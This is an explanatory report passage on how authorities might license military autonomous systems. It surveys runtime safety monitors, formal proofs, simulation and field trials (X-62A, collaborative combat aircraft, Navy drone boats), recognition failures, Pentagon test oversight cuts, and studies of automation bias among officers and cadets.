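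For machines with complicated motion, engineers may struggle to write the monitor's rule by hand, so they can instead train a second neural network, called a "neural certificate", to separate safe states from unsafe ones. If the network's output meets certain mathematical conditions, it amounts to a proof of safety, but checking those conditions for every state in advance can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking them while the machine is operating. This is a smaller task, but a check may fail in mid-flight, so a backup has to be ready. Much of this work still consists of designs and research agendas, so a licensing authority can ask for these methods to be used but has fewer results to rely on.

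### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this type on F-16 fighters since September 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors a human pilot, who may faint in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths.

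The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override it.

Its designers followed three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The last two conflict, because an early recovery is safer but would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. The system therefore acts very late. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, explains that the system should activate only when it must to prevent a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in its first save, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second".

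In the latest count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system, and the US Navy plans to put it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Before the Air Force fielded the system, a forecast quoted by DefenceTalk predicted that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the Air Force's F-16s. The record looks consistent with that forecast, though the count includes at least one pilot from an allied air force.

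These saves are strong evidence that the system works when it is needed. They do not give a failure rate, because a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries it made unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but the saves alone cannot confirm that figure.

A monitor also depends on its inputs. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that hid the aircraft's flight path and altitude. The aircraft did not have the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), and FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes the air force's efforts to get it sooner. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that Auto GCAS would not have worked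 if the mission computer had failed, because it takes data from that computer. Identical copies of a program also share the same faults, and *GURU* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry's established defence is to use different designs. An authority should ask which sensors and computers a drone's monitor shares with the controller it checks.

Ground collision is also an unusually easy problem because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. After a recovery, a conscious pilot can often carry on with the mission.

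### A commanding officer's trust and a landing checklist

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) examines what might replace the pilot in naval certification. When US Navy engineers clear an aircraft as safe to fly, they assume that a qualified pilot will fly it. To command a naval helicopter, a pilot needs at least 500 flight hours, 150 of them in helicopters, and must complete a training syllabus and face a board of senior officers. The squadron's commanding officer makes the final decision and has to trust the pilot's judgement when things go wrong. One commanding officer asks candidates a question with no right answer, about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery.

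Costello, a naval officer, looked for evidence that could replace this trust in a single task, landing a helicopter at an unprepared site. Navy pilots use a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello turned it into a diagram of states, such as "monitor the approach", with rules for moving between them. The helicopter would apply eight yes-or-no tests to each site. Of the 256 possible combinations of results, only a pass on all eight would permit a landing. If a condition failed during the approach, the helicopter would fly its escape route and start again. Within these limits, it could choose its own landing spot.

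Costello wrote the rules in PVS, a theorem-proving program, and applied the model to 11 hypothetical sites. It accepted the one site that met every condition and rejected the other 10, which each failed one condition. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the tests would be enough, provided the assumptions held.

The model assumed away most of what could go wrong, including inadequate sensor data and software that could not tell a dangerous obstacle from a harmless one. Costello states clearly that the analysis did not formally verify the software. It showed that the rules were consistent, but not that they were correct. For example, one test requires a headwind of 2 to 20 knots. Read literally, it would reject a landing in still air, although Costello elsewhere treats an empty football field in calm wind as an easy case. A theorem prover would accept the rule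 with or without the 2-knot minimum.

Costello also analysed flights by a converted UH-1 helicopter. These flights tested the same task, but the helicopter used existing landing software from Aurora Flight Sciences, not a program built from the PVS model. In six controlled flights, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings and met the requirements that Costello assessed. In 15 further flights around a Marine exercise in the Californian desert, it made 46 more, but it also rejected sites that the safety pilot considered usable. The software treated small shrubs as obstacles, as well as sandbags that Marines had laid out to show where to land.

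Costello found that none of the landing decisions would have been unsafe, but judged the system unsuitable for the mission. Senior officers who qualify pilots unanimously agreed that it had not earned the equivalent of a pilot's qualification. In the terms used earlier, the helicopter did well at avoiding what must never happen but poorly at achieving what must eventually happen. However, on two flights outside the landing task, the safety pilot had to take over near trees because the software had been slow to add the trees to its map.

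In a separate simulation, Costello tried to quantify one of the assumptions. An uncrewed fighter located a threat aircraft by radar and infrared, and Costello ran 729 combinations of sensor error. The results gave two inequalities for how much error the fighter could tolerate before its information was too poor for sound decisions. An authority could use such a limit as a licensed condition, though this one came from a single simulated scenario.

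### Requirements that forbid

Programme offices usually write down what a system must do. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that programme offices should also write "negative requirements", which state what the system must not do under any conditions. They focus on uncrewed submarines, which often cannot contact an operator. Examples of negative requirements include a ban on entering restricted areas, limits on interaction with sensitive infrastructure, and a rule that certain sensor faults must end the mission.

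Fasano and Silva would put these rules in a separate "sidecar" program that runs beside the mission software and blocks forbidden actions. They suggest giving the sidecar to a different contractor, so that the company responsible for mission performance does not also control the limits. Each rule would trace back to an identified hazard, law or policy, and engineers would check every new version of the mission software against the same rules. This would help with relicensing because the list of forbidden actions could stay fixed while the mission software changed every week.

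Fasano and Silva proposed the sidecar as a concept and did not build or test one. Their examples vary widely in difficulty. A restricted area is a set of coordinates, so engineers could treat it much like the border. The submarine can follow a rule about sensitive infrastructure only if it can recognise a cable or pipeline, or has it on a map. Prohibitions can also conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority. For example, a submarine with failing sensors might have to surface to end its mission safely, in waters where another rule forbids surfacing.

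### Where proof stops

Nobody can write a formal definition of a hostile vehicle. "Carries a gun" also describes friendly vehicles, and "is not on our list of friendly vehicles" also describes civilian ones, such as farmers' trucks. A definition based on markings, radio signals or behaviour would fail as soon as the enemy changed them. Engineers can prove some things about an image classifier, for instance that a slight change in brightness will not alter its answer for a given picture, but that answer may still be wrong. Proof can't replace evidence about perception from trials, or an officer's judgement about what a vehicle is doing.

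Engineers can still prove limits on what software does with an uncertain label. If a program proposes targets, a monitor could block any that are within 500 metres of a listed hospital or were last seen more than ten minutes ago. Engineers could prove that these rules hold for the recorded positions and times. The rules would not protect an unlisted field hospital or a civilian truck that the classifier had labelled as a rocket launcher.

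The backup can also make the mission fail. A drone that lands when its navigation fails may give the enemy its camera and photographs. One that returns home leaves the company commander without a picture of the ridge. If a monitor sends a drone home on one flight in ten, at most nine flights in ten can succeed, however good the rest of the drone is. Testers should therefore count these returns as mission failures even when the monitor was right to act. They should also expect enemies to trigger returns deliberately, because an enemy who learns that jamming sends the drones home can keep them out of a valley by jamming alone.

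## Evidence from simulation and field trials

The border proof holds only if the drone starts braking within half a second and its position error stays below five metres. Engineers test these assumptions by running the system, first in simulation and then in the field. Trials are also the main source of evidence about perception, which nobody can prove correct.

### From the simulator to the exercise

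Testers usually start with a cheap, artificial trial and gradually replace the artificial parts with real ones. At each stage, they learn little about the things they hold fixed.

| Stage | What is real | What testers hold fixed | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The decision software | Weather, sensors, traffic and enemy, as the modellers wrote them | Anything the modellers left out |
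| Hardware in the loop | The software and the computer it will run on, sometimes with its sensors | The outside world, which a simulator supplies as signals | Mud, glare, vibration, wind |
| Controlled field trial | The whole vehicle, on a range | Route, time of day, traffic | Surprises, and mistakes by ordinary users |
| Operational test | The vehicle, the troops who will use it, and people playing the enemy | Safety limits, and the enemy's equipment and tactics as testers imagine them | What a real enemy would do |

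Each stage of testing can reveal problems that earlier stages missed. In simulation, the self-driving supply vehicle's software might brake correctly for a thousand pedestrians. When engineers connect the vehicle's real computer to the simulation, they might discover that braking starts late if two cameras send data at once. On the range, mud might cover a lens. In an exercise, a tired soldier might park a lorry across the depot exit, leaving the vehicle waiting behind it all night.

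The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether it does the job it is meant for. With AI, testers have to address some operational questions during developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) tells developmental testers to examine emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming to avoid costly rework.

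### How testers validate a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of missions overnight, while a field exercise might allow a few dozen. Testers therefore use simulation to cover a wide range of missions and live trials to check the simulation. They verify that the simulator computes what its designers intended, and validate it by comparing its predictions with reality. An official then accredits, or in effect licenses, the simulator for a stated purpose.

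Suppose a simulator predicts how far away the reconnaissance drone will detect a power line. The engineers write down the predictions before they fly. In daylight the simulator predicts 80 metres, and 20 flights give an average of 77. At dusk it predicts 60 metres, and the flights give 25. An authority could accept simulated results for daylight but not for dusk. If the engineers then adjust the simulator to match the dusk flights, they need new dusk flights to check it.

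They should also compare the spread of detection distances. If real distances in daylight range from 20 to 130 metres and simulated ones only from 75 to 85, the averages may agree while the simulation leaves out the flights on which the drone hits the line.

Measuring distances also provides more information per flight than counting crashes. If the simulator predicts a crash on 1 per cent of flights, 20 flights without a crash fit that prediction, but they also fit a crash rate of 10 per cent.

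Simulated scenarios are hardest to validate when they cannot be reproduced in live flight. The Pentagon's operational test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), relied on a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment to finish testing the F-35 fighter. DOT&E credits it with making adequate testing possible, because it allowed scenarios with dense enemy defences that testers could not stage in open air. Testers therefore could not check those scenarios directly against live flights, and had to infer the simulator's accuracy from easier scenarios that they could fly.

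That argument depends on good models of enemy equipment, which are scarce. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. The report also found that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because there were too few resources to validate the simulations.

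### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI agents for dogfighting. The agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, less than three years after the programme began with simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and flown the X-62A against a crewed F-16.

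An official who works with the aircraft told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it is critical to fly agents trained in simulation to check how live flight differs from the simulator. The published accounts give few results on that difference. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots on board never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often the software beat the human pilot. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the programme manager said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely.

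The trial succeeded by that standard. It supports permitting further tests of new agents in this aircraft, over a range, with safety pilots on board. It doesn't support much more, partly because the flights tested a series of different systems. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Even if the software hadn't changed, 21 flights without a takeover would only rule out takeovers on more than about 13 per cent of flights.

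The X-62A also has a safety trip system, which lets the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. With the trip system and the pilots in place, a bad agent would probably waste a flight rather than destroy the aircraft. A fighter without them would need a separate case.

### The uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two models are the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril.

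In February 2026 a Vengeance flew for more than four hours using autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. An operator on the ground sent commands, which the aircraft carried out "with high accuracy", according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). The company did not give the number of commands, their difficulty or the number of errors. Collins described a flight paired with crewed fighters, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Collins Aerospace tests Sidekick autonomy software in YFQ-42A flight*, but General Atomics mentioned only the operator on the ground.

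A licensing authority would need to know, for instance, that the operator sent 200 commands, that the aircraft carried out 197 correctly, and that all three failures followed a weak radio signal. Without this information, the flight justifies only more flights of the same kind, in test airspace, with an operator who can intervene.

The licensing authority could ask for simulation logs, hardware-in-the-loop records and flight data. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that these records can help lawyers judge whether autonomy software behaves predictably, though proprietary algorithms limit how closely the government can inspect it. Mako also describes a three-hour flight in April 2026 in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software in mid-air. Switching is convenient for buyers, but a licence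 for such an aircraft would have to name each permitted program and version and cover the switch itself.

Both models have now fired a missile. On 15 July 2026 a Fury launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's software received the target data, and a human operator then authorised the shot, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) on Primary Ignition, an investors' site that draws on trade press reports. In November a Vengeance fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay, Stassis reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026). It had first flown with inert weapons so that testers could check its handling and response to commands, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

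Both aircraft fired at "digital targets", which exist only as data. The firings are good evidence that the aircraft can carry and release this missile and act on the operator's order, but little evidence that they can find a real opponent or tell a bomber from an airliner. An authority could license each model for further firings on a human's order, at targets identified by a trusted source other than the aircraft.

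In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a Fury broad instructions in flight, and the Fury's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot directed a single aircraft. A licence based on this flight should allow only one Fury per pilot, since directing four while flying the F-22 may be much harder. Another validation event was due in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

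### Drone boats off California

The US Navy's trials went worse, and outsiders can learn more from them. In July 2025 the Navy was demonstrating its autonomous boats off the California coast when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The moving boat approached at high speed and rode up on a wave, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

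A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Three months before the collision, the Navy's procurement office had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled one maker's boats.

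The earlier success and the later accidents are compatible. A boat that follows commands well on its own can still hit a stalled neighbour, and a boat and its software can each work alone but fail when connected. Tate and colleagues worried about this when they considered licensing components separately.

The Navy declined to comment on the accidents, and outsiders cannot estimate a failure rate without knowing the number of runs. Two accidents are still enough to justify limits. Until engineers had found and fixed the causes, an authority could reasonably allow single boats in closed waters, forbid groups, and forbid towing with people nearby unless the crew had physically disabled the drone's engine.

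### Why recognition results do not carry over

Recognition software learns from labelled images, and its test score depends heavily on which images the testers hold back from training. Suppose developers film ten missile launchers from a low-flying drone on two sunny days. They extract 10,000 frames, train the software on 8,000 chosen at random and test it on the other 2,000. It gets 98 per cent right. But neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, so the test images are almost the same as those used in training.

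A harder test uses conditions that were absent from training. The developers train on the two sunny days and test on other launchers, in snow, from a greater height. The score will probably fall, and the authority needs to know by how much.

The best-known military example is from 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen from a slanting angle. The team then tested it on images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the errors.

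Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images, did so about 60 per cent of the time. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Soldiers may do worse in snow too, but Bloomberg gave no figure for that.

Disguise is harder still, because people choose it in response to the software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a DARPA robot whose engineers spent six days training it to detect Marines. The next day, all eight Marines who tried to reach it undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed them. The software had learned what walking people look like, so its earlier good results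 had depended on the Marines walking.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since these examples. ObjectNet, a set of photographs published in 2019, shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Recognition programs of that time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ordinary test photographs. Most of that gap had closed by 2025, when DINOv3, an image model from Meta, scored nearly 80 per cent on ObjectNet and about 88 per cent on the ordinary set.

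This is good reason to expect newer software to handle a change of camera angle far better than the 2021 program. It is weaker evidence about disguise, because the people who photographed objects for ObjectNet weren't trying to disguise them. Little public data breaks down the performance of current military software by angle, weather and disguise. Developers can simulate snow and camouflage, but they need to test the software on real snow and camouflage to find out whether it makes the same mistakes.

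A licence for recognition software should therefore name the sensor, the range of viewing angles, the ground cover and the types of vehicle in the tests. Simpson's program might have earned a licence only for slanting views of single missiles. Such limits are practical because an officer can check the angle of a camera or see that snow has fallen. But officers have no way to check whether the enemy has started using cardboard boxes as disguises, so the authority also needs testers who keep inventing disguises after the software is in use, and a rule that suspends the licence when a disguise works.

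### Measuring ethical difficulty

Some of the most important behaviour has no obvious unit of measurement. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a method they are developing with DARPA funding.

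In their example, an armed drone may attack small enemy convoys inside set zones. It finds a convoy in one of them, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The evaluators proceed as follows:

1. They score how difficult the situation is, before any trial.
2. They score the drone's capability from its design and its test records.
3. They run many variants of the mission in simulation and score what the drone does.

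The scores combine into a readiness level for each of five principles, such as responsibility. A level of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it just meets the law as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark conduct that goes beyond what the law requires, such as accepting a disadvantage to reduce harm to civilians. As in a dependability case, a tree of claims connects the levels to observations from the simulation.

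Arkin and colleagues report no results for any system, so the method cannot yet justify a licence. Their example also begins after the drone has correctly identified the convoy as hostile, a step at which recognition software may well fail. The method does record what the drone senses in simulation, but the score for that step is only as good as the simulated images. A 20 per cent improvement on legality is also hard to interpret. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a strike near a hospital is lawful at all, and a scale that starts from one lawyer's answer would hide the disagreement.

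Scoring the difficulty of the situation separately from the system is promising. An authority could license a drone to act without an officer's decision only in situations of low difficulty. This rule would work for hospitals and apartment buildings, which are on maps, but it could fail to account for a taxi that arrives a minute before the strike.

### Who runs the tests

Organisations that wanted the systems to succeed ran most of these trials or supplied the accounts of them. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 as an independent check, after scandals over poor weapons testing, and the office reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress. Part of its mission is to establish in which conditions a weapon performs well and in which it has deficiencies, which comes close to listing the conditions in which the weapon could be licensed.

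Its latest annual report, from March 2026, rates equipment of all kinds:

| Rating | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in operations | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable for use (reliability, safety, training) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

With only 11 systems, the fall in effectiveness may be due to chance. If the long-run rate had not changed, four or fewer successes would still occur in about one year in five. The testing itself is more worrying. DOT&E judged the tests fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and 10 of its 28 evaluation reports lacked enough data for a full assessment. Sometimes the tested version differed from the one units received. Such results would hardly justify a licence, though they would support further trials.

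The office's main findings on AI concern testing resources. It needs more people skilled in software integration and data analysis to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and it wants the Pentagon to build a credible simulated range for autonomous systems. None of the report's programme chapters covers the uncrewed combat aircraft or the drone boats.

The office has meanwhile lost most of its staff. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law, and forecast savings of more than $300 million a year. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). They had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because it merged some entries on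 its oversight list.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. Staff told the auditors that units were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. According to the annual report, DOT&E was too short of staff in August 2025 to observe a cybersecurity assessment of the Pentagon's office software. The cuts also ended DOT&E's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate and colleagues wrote the licensing proposal, and staff lost access to the institute's test data for about two months.

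The fastest programmes receive the least oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the main fast-track route. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, since an enemy who read a list of the conditions in which a drone fails would know when to attack. But the law requires an unclassified version, and critics see the removal as part of a wider retreat from oversight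 (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). People with a military access card can still read the reports, so a commander may lose little, but outside researchers can no longer use them to check a maker's claims.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to reverse the cuts. As of May 2026, GAO had found no justification from the Pentagon for the cuts. In June the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload. Even if everyone in its 45 civilian posts oversaw programmes, each person would have nearly four to oversee.

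## Studies of how commanders and operators rely on machines

A test office that knew a target-recognition program's exact error rate still could not predict how many wrong strikes would follow, because that also depends on what officers do with the program's proposals. One officer may examine every image, while another approves whatever the software marks. Tate therefore suggested that an authority might approve only certain combinations of people and machine.

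Even highly autonomous equipment usually works in a team with people. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the most important dangers come from friction within these teams. A licensing authority therefore needs evidence about how the people in them behave.

### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Psychologists call over-reliance "automation bias" and unjustified rejection of a machine's advice "algorithm aversion".

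Suppose an officer and a program each examine 100 images of vehicles and decide which show rocket launchers. The ground is bare in 80 images and covered with snow in 20. The officer is right on 85 per cent of each group. The program is right on 78 of the 80 images with bare ground but only 10 of the 20 with snow.

| How the officer uses the program | Right on bare ground (of 80) | Right in snow (of 20) | Total right |
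|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Accepts every answer | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Accepts it on bare ground, ignores it in snow | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| Ignores it on bare ground, accepts it in snow | 68 | 10 | 78 |

An officer who accepts every answer gets 88 right, slightly more than when working alone, and may conclude that trusting the program improves results. Then the unit moves north and every image has snow in it. The officer who still accepts every answer now gets half of them wrong, but would have been right 85 per cent of the time without the program.

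The result in the last row is worse than the officer or the program would achieve alone. An officer could easily get this result by losing trust in the program after one silly mistake on bare ground, then relying on it in snow because those images are hard to read. To get 95 right, the officer needs to know that the program is unreliable in snow, rather than to trust it more or less overall.

Military crews have made mistakes both by relying too much on machines and by relying on them too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries killed three allied or American airmen. The automated identification system made an error, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz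 and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Few experiments have studied how commanders and operators rely on machines. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews research on trust in autonomous weapons and warns against both over-trust and under-trust. More than half of the works it lists are position papers, and only three are surveys.

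The largest experiment is by Horowitz and Kahn, who tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, the experimenters gave them advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

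People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overestimate how much they understand.

That may be right, but the curve includes good changes of answer, such as correcting a wrong answer after correct advice. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are a better sign of calibration. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. The statistical models also explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in who changed an answer, so an authority could not use a questionnaire about AI to pick reliable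 operators.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
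| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were misled about half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. However, the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but say they cannot prove it. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

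The alarming figures for rejected advice are probably misleading, because they seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected correct advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included AI advice. The study counts 516, nearly all of them.

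Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. This matters for licensing because, if officers respond as the cadets did, a clear statement of which tests a system has passed could help them rely on it appropriately, while a false or vague statement could do as much harm.

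Both experiments probably understate how strong automation bias is with reliable equipment. The advice participants received was wrong about half the time, which might have made even a fairly inattentive person suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 good proposals in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

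*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, examined a task closer to a real decision about force. Eighty-one Australian trainee officers operated a simulated remote gun in 2024. Each watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

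Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, although they needed help. Estimates from the fitted model put their accuracy in one set of sharp clips at about 93 per cent when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras.

The experimenters had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. People may also prefer to rely on their own eyes. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will always defer to a screen. It also suggests that a general warning such as "this software can make mistakes" is a poor way to calibrate reliance, because it doesn't help people decide which labels to doubt.

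### What officers say they trust

Studies of more senior officers have mostly used questionnaires. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the officers from whom the US military will draw its future generals and admirals. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a sample of nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings in total.

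Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The features of the technology varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports these changes on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust):

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
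| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Large contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

These are sensible priorities. One officer wrote something close to a licence condition, asking for precision above 95 per cent in strike systems with no human to hold accountable. But the descriptions included outcomes that no commander knows before launching an attack, such as how many civilians died, so the officers were partly rating how a war had gone. The ratings show what the officers want from a system, but not whether they would notice if it failed to provide it.

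A second survey at the same colleges found that officers' support for AI did not always match their trust in it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, compared four uses of AI with a baseline that did not specify the use. Trust fell by 18.8 per cent for AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and by 10.5 per cent when the oversight was human. Support rose by about 6.5 per cent for AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but trust did not rise to match. An officer's signature on a request for new equipment is therefore weak evidence that the officer expects it to work.

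Junior people may be more tolerant of inaccuracy. When Lushenko extended the first survey to nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities, they were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed most to the mission. Yet the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice. The studies involved different cadets and asked different questions, and the accuracy someone demands of a system does not necessarily predict how carefully they will check its answers.

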